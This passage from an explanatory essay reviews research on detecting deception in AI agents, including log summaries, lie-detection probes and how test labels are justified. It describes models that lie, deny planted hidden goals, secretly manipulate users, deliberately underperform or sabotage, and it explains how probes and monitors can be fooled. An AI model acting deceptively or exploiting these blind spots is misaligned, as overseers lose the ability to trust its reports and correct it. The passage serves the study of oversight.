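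The list of assumptions may be the most useful part of the design for that problem. It covers choices the user didn't specify, such as whether the family lived in Washington State, and those are the choices a wrong aim can influence most. Participants liked the list, and some used it to find errors. But they worried about what it might leave out, and several said they couldn't tell whether the agent had missed better sources.

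### Logs too long to read

Overseers often won't have time to read the full record. For *LH-Deception* (2025), an expert spent three hours reviewing one log of 16 rounds of an agent's work to check an AI auditor's judgments. At that rate, a full-time reviewer would get through about 13 logs a week. The careful reading did allow the expert to distinguish errors from deception, which matters for oversight. The expert and the AI auditor both treated a small arithmetic slip in one round as an error. They both treated another round as deception because the agent had inflated an important number tenfold and cited a false formula to support it. They disagreed on only one of the 16 rounds.

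Nine experienced users told Chen and colleagues that long reasoning text is hard to follow because it is repetitive and the model keeps revising earlier steps, which makes it difficult to connect conclusions to premises. The researchers built a tool that draws these connections as a diagram and marks suspected errors. Using the diagram to examine a wrong answer about 1977 baseball statistics, one user saw that the model had first given a figure with the words "but I'm not sure" and later treated it as established without new evidence. Sixteen people rated the tool highly, but the study had no comparison group, so it doesn't show that the tool helped them find more errors.

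People could read a summary of the log instead, but the summary is another explanation that may be unfaithful. In *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026) had a language model summarize agents' logs in a single step. In a human evaluation based on 32 logs, 46% of the summaries that the model managed to produce got the lowest rating for faithfulness to the log. An AI judge rated the overall quality of 83% of the summaries positively, compared with 22% in the human evaluation. An overseer who relies on one model to summarize a log and another to check the summary could therefore miss many problems.

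Vineis and colleagues got better results by splitting the work into smaller steps. Their software divides the user's request into separate requirements. For each one, it records whether the agent acts as if it has met the requirement and whether anything in the log supports this. If nothing does, the software labels the requirement "ungrounded". A language model then writes the summary from these records. Human evaluators judged all 32 of the resulting summaries at least partly faithful to the log.

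If the purchasing agent reported the lowest price without opening the other offers, this method should flag it. However, the evaluation tested the quality of the summaries, not whether they help people catch more errors. The method also depends on what the log contains, and it would have nothing to flag if the favoured supplier was the cheapest.

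## Which explanations still work when a model is trying to deceive?

A model that has picked up the wrong goal by accident has no reason to hide it. If someone asks the purchasing agent with a favourite supplier whether anything besides the terms of the offers affected its choice, it may get the answer wrong because it can't report its own processing accurately. A deceptive agent benefits from giving the answer a well-aligned agent would give, which is easy to guess here. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) note in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that a sufficiently capable schemer (a model that deceives people to get past their safety checks) would be extremely hard to tell from an honest model by its behaviour.

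In a hypothetical example, an overseer asks purchasing agents whether anything else influenced their decisions. Aligned and deceptive agents both say no 95% of the time, while agents that have the wrong goal but answer honestly say no only 40% of the time. A denial would therefore help the overseer tell aligned agents from honest agents with the wrong goal, but not from deceptive ones.

| | Agents | Expected to answer "no" | Share of all "no" answers |
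|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 80 | 76 | 84.9% |
| Wrong goal, honest | 10 | 4 | 4.5% |
| Wrong goal, deceptive | 10 | 9.5 | 10.6% |

A "no" is worth something, since it lowers the chance of a wrong goal from 20% to about 15%. But the whole reduction comes from the honest agents. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an agent is deceptive rather than aligned are

$$\frac{P(\text{"no"} \mid \text{deceptive})}{P(\text{"no"} \mid \text{aligned})} \times \frac{P(\text{deceptive})}{P(\text{aligned})} = \frac{0.95}{0.95} \times \frac{10}{80} = \frac{1}{8}$$

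The odds were also 1 to 8 before anyone asked, so the answer didn't change them. A longer or more persuasive answer wouldn't change them either if both kinds of agent would give it equally often.

The argument's weak point is the assumption that the two frequencies are equal. A deceptive model has to predict what an aligned one would say and give that answer every time, and it may sometimes fail. But even if the deceptive agents here failed in a quarter of their interviews, a "no" would lower the odds only from 1:8 to about 1:10.

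### Who supplies the explanation

Whether a model can tailor an explanation depends more on where the explanation comes from than on what kind it is. Each of the four kinds can come from the model or from another source.

| Explanation | From the model | From elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Causal-mechanistic | It states what influenced it | Researchers read or change its internal values |
| Contrastive | It picks the foil and describes the consequences | The overseer picks the foil, and separate software works out the consequences |
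| Counterfactual | It predicts what it would have done | The overseer edits the input and runs it again |
| Justificatory | It gives its reasons | The overseer checks the facts, or a critic argues the other side |

A deceptive model controls everything in the middle column. It can state a false cause as easily as a false justification, as Pando's models with false explanations did. Danry and colleagues found that giving reasons makes a false claim more convincing. The model has much less control over the right-hand column, although a capable one might recognize a test or learn to compute in ways that make a tool's results wrong. Changing the source helps least with justifications, because checking the facts shows only whether the decision is defensible.

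Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) tested how much it helps people to see an account of an agent's aims that the agent didn't write for them, in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*. 488 people asked an AI agent for advice, for example about managing money. The researchers had secretly told the agent to steer people towards something harmful, such as high-risk decisions. Before each reply, the agent planned which manipulative tactic and which hidden incentive to use, if any. For about half of the participants, the interface used this plan to highlight the manipulative phrase, name the tactic and describe the incentive.

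With these disclosures, people's beliefs moved 3.3 points towards the agent's aim on a 100-point scale, 78% less than the 15.3 points without them. The source of the labels mattered a lot. When two of the researchers labelled 100 replies from the text alone, they agreed only moderately with each other, and an AI classifier's labels matched theirs little better than chance.

Every agent in the experiment was manipulative, so the experiment didn't measure how often the same warnings would turn people against an honest one. The interface also told people that the chatbot could be manipulative, which may account for some of the effect. And the agent wrote its plan as instructed, without trying to conceal anything, which an overseer can't expect of a deceptive model. The result is best read as an estimate of how much a true account of an agent's aims would help people who could get one. Even with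 such an account, about 40% of people's messages to the agent showed no resistance, and fewer than 5% challenged its motives.

### How well people detect lies

Decades of research suggest that people mostly can't tell when someone is lying to them, which makes the source of an explanation matter more. The standard reference is a 2006 meta-analysis by Bond and DePaulo, which covered 206 studies and 24,483 judges. *In their own words* summarizes its results: people without aids or training were right 54% of the time, identifying 47% of lies and 61% of truths. These rates give a $d'$ (sensitivity) of about 0.2 and a slight reluctance to call anything a lie, which is sensible in daily life, where most statements are true.

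Chance can't explain the small advantage over guessing, as *Five Reasons Why I Am Skeptical That Indirect or Unconscious Lie Detection* stresses. But professional experience doesn't seem to increase it much. *The effect of statement type and repetition on deception detection* reports average accuracy of 54.5% for groups such as police officers, judges and psychiatrists, and 53.3% for novices.

People seem to do about as badly with language models. *RogueAI* (Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which visitors to an Italian science festival questioned two copies of GPT-4.1 about an incident such as a stolen password. One copy had instructions to tell the truth, and the other had permission to lie. Players could ask each copy up to four questions before deciding which one to shut down. They chose correctly in 235 of 415 games (56.6%). For a choice between two options,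 that corresponds to a $d'$ of about 0.24, close to the figure for human liars.

Asking more questions didn't help players. Those who made a direct accusation did worse than those who didn't (50.6% against 60.2%), perhaps because they had already made up their minds, or because the accusation gave the liar a chance to deny it convincingly. Yet the transcripts contained usable clues. The lying copy hedged in 30% of its answers, compared with 17% for the truthful one, and asked the player a question three times as often. A simple classifier that used only stylistic features like these was right 75.6% of the time.

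The classifier was trained on other games with known answers, which an overseer wouldn't have. The clues may also be specific to this model and its instructions. Still, players concentrated on the two copies' claims, although most of the evidence was in how the copies expressed them.

In the study by Xu and colleagues, individual raters without help got 77.8% of questions right on a deception set called Hidden Agenda and 73.3% on one called Web of Lies, but only 43.8% on SHADE-Arena, where an agent may be carrying out a secret side task during ordinary work. People noticed warning signs familiar from everyday fraud, while GPT-5-mini was better at finding sabotage within routine operations. GPT-5-mini's confidence didn't predict whether it was right about deception, so an overseer couldn't use that confidence to decide which cases needed a human.

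### Deception features and lie detectors

An explanation drawn from a model's internal values could in principle avoid the Bayesian problem, because two models that give the same answer may process it differently if one represents it as false.

The most direct approach is to look for a feature labelled "deception". In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tried this with a party game in which one player secretly leads a side that loses if that player is exposed. They gave models a made-up record of six rounds in which the other players demanded to know the model's allegiance. All 38 models lied at least once. But most of the sparse autoencoder features automatically labelled with terms such as "deception and betrayal" stayed inactive during the lies, and only one, labelled as secrecy in interactions, was reliably active.

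The researchers also turned more than 100 deception-related features up and down in Llama 3.3 70B, and the model kept lying. Adjusting banana features in the same way did stop it from mentioning bananas. Either the deception features were mislabeled, or the lying didn't depend on any one of them.

Unlabelled features, taken together, were more informative. Across 149 prompts that invited a model to trade on inside information, the overall pattern of feature activity separated cases where the model made the trade from cases where it refused. But a model can trade illegally without lying about it, so this is weaker evidence about deception than it may seem. The features that best separated the two groups concerned quantities, securities regulation and trade execution, which suggests they may have been tracking the trade itself. The study is also preliminary, because some models played the party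 game only a few times.

A probe is a classifier, often a very simple one, that doesn't rely on labels. Researchers train it on a model's internal values during known lies and known honest answers. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested two kinds of probe and two other detectors. Across 31 models with between 2 billion and a trillion parameters, all four were better at detecting lies that a prompt had asked for when the model was more capable.

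They then trained 13 models to have a hidden behaviour and deny it. One treated the user as a woman. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it used the feminine form of the verb, but when asked directly about the user's gender, it said it had no information. The table compares the detectors on prompted lies and on lies from these trained models. Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies flagged and the share of honest answers passed. AUROC measures how reliably a detector scores lies above honest answers. Guessing gives 0.5 on both measures.

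| Detector | Balanced accuracy: prompted, trained | AUROC: prompted, trained |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the answer itself | 0.85, 0.52 | 0.91, 0.75 |
| Probe on the reply to "did you lie?" | 0.81, 0.65 | 0.87, 0.75 |
| Classifier of replies to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85, 0.50 | 0.93, 0.62 |

The fall in balanced accuracy overstates the probe's failure, because part of it comes from where the threshold was set. An AUROC of 0.75 corresponds to a $d'$ of roughly 0.95, about half of what the first probe achieved on prompted lies, so the scores still carried information about who was lying. The researchers had set the threshold on ordinary chats, and it was badly placed for the trained models. An overseer would have the same problem, since nobody can set a threshold on lies they haven't yet identified.

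The fourth detector, a language model that read the reasoning text, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained lies. That figure overstates the detector's ability, because Cooney and colleagues kept only cases in which the reasoning text revealed the hidden belief.

### What the detectors respond to

A probe can score well by detecting something that often accompanies lying rather than lying itself. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight earlier probes on 8,916 answers, half of them from models playing characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. Most of the probes appeared to do well on Llama 3.3 70B when the true answers came from a normal assistant and the false ones from a character, but they could have done so by detecting the character's instructions. When true and false answers followed the same instructions,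 the AUROC of the "did you lie?" probe fell from 0.90 to 0.33, which means it usually rated the false answer as more honest than the true one.

Another test asked for a sum with the answer in square brackets, then offered a correct answer in round brackets and a wrong one in square brackets. All but one of the earlier probes did worse than guessing, apparently because they were detecting disobedience. This is a serious flaw for oversight, because a model that lies on its deployer's instructions is obeying them. Von Klinski and colleagues largely fixed it by adding training examples in which the instructions demanded the false answer. Their new probe scored 0.98 on true and false answers given after the same instructions. They expect that other confusions remain undiscovered.

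More varied training also helped in *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026), which trained larger probes on 163,016 conversations. The researchers tested the probes on eight models with hidden goals, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues. They asked each model about its own hidden goal and about goals it didn't have, so the same denial was a lie from one model and the truth from another, and no reader of the text could tell which was which. With the reasoning text removed, the probes' AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.997 for five of the models and just over 0.8 for two. It was 0.63 for the last model, which underperformed at maths on purpose.

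The probes also did well on falsehoods that no experimenter had planted. Models developed in China sometimes repeat official positions on politically sensitive questions and sometimes answer truthfully, which suggests that they have learned the accurate answers. The probes separated the two kinds of answer with an AUROC of at least 0.98 on all but the smallest of the models tested.

A method that needs far fewer resources did as well as the probe on the hidden goals, however. After each denial, Hollinsworth and colleagues asked the model whether it had responded truthfully and measured how strongly it leaned towards "yes" or "no", regardless of which it would have said. Both methods had a median AUROC of 0.91. These models had learned to deny their goals but still leaned towards admitting the lie when asked about it, which a more thoroughly deceptive model might not do.

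For one of the eight models, the probe worked in one setting and was useless in another. The model steered business customers towards a fictional cloud provider, behaved normally with free users, and denied to both that it had this goal. With business customers, the probe flagged 94% of the false denials and 2% of honest ones. If an overseer had thought there was a 10% chance of a hidden goal, a flag would raise that estimate to 84%, and no flag would lower it to 0.7%. With free users, the probe flagged 2% of both false and honest denials, so either result would leave the estimate at 10%. An overseer who tested the model only as a free user would therefore have learned nothing about how it treated business customers. The researchers suggest that the character the model adopts for free users may not "believe" it has the goal, in which case its denial isn't quite a lie.

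An accurate detector helps only if the person using it believes its verdicts. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people who tried to detect lies with the help of an accurate AI detector reached an AUROC of 0.76, while the detector alone reached 0.90, so they would have done better to adopt its verdicts unchanged.

### How does anyone know the test cases are deceptive?

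All these scores depend on labels marking which answers were deceptive. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda argue that such labels are hard to justify because strategic deception depends on a model's beliefs and goals.

Some deceptive behaviour is only a reflex. A stick insect misleads birds without intending to, and a dog that whines at the door to get into the garden may just have learned that whining works. One test would be whether the dog changes tactics when its owner is clearly sceptical. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably more like the insect than like a bluffing poker player, and a detector that works on it may not work on a model that plans its deception.

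Other apparent lies may be fiction. One widely used test casts the model as a secret service agent who has to hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with stage directions ("I snap to attention, my posture ramrod straight") before giving its false assurance. When asked who would write prompts like those in the test, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. The test counts the reply as dishonest, but the model may have treated the request as a writing exercise.

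A prompt can also change what a model believes. When the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, it kept saying it was Qwen under ordinary questioning. "I am Qwen" may not be a lie in that conversation, even though it contradicts what Gemini says elsewhere.

Instead of looking for intent, Hollinsworth and colleagues try to detect statements that the model believes to be false. This misses some deception, since an agent can mislead by giving only its acceptable reasons, even if they are all true. An overseer can partly make up for this by asking a direct question that the agent must answer with either an admission or a falsehood. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda think the approach is promising but still open to their objections, because someone has to establish what the model believes. Von Klinski and colleagues count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the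 model says as a normal assistant, even when the model is role-playing, reasoning that the user receives the same false content either way.

Cooney and colleagues tried to verify the models' beliefs by looking for them in the reasoning text, then checking whether those beliefs affected behaviour on unfamiliar tasks. The better of their two base models acted on its planted belief about the user's gender in 78% of such cases. They also surveyed seven families of models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets, and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. Poor results on those models may therefore not reflect a flaw in the detectors.

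They admit that verification is circular. Proving that a model believes the opposite of what it says is already a way of detecting the lie. The test set can therefore contain only lies that some method can expose. The hidden-goal tests by Hollinsworth and colleagues have the same limitation, because they include only lies that a reader of the reasoning text had flagged.

How much this matters depends on what the detector is for. Cooney and colleagues distinguish two hopes. The strong hope, which they consider well out of reach, is that a detector could support confident claims about beliefs, such as that there is at least a 95% chance that a model doesn't believe it has a particular goal. The weak hope, which they consider plausible, is that a detector could be one of several tools for finding bad behaviour. For that purpose, researchers can skip the question of belief and measure whether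 the detector helps them catch models that do harm. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda also accept that a detector trained on simple lies might work on strategic ones. But they worry that nobody could currently show that it did, and that a developer would want such evidence before pausing a deployment because of a probe's result.
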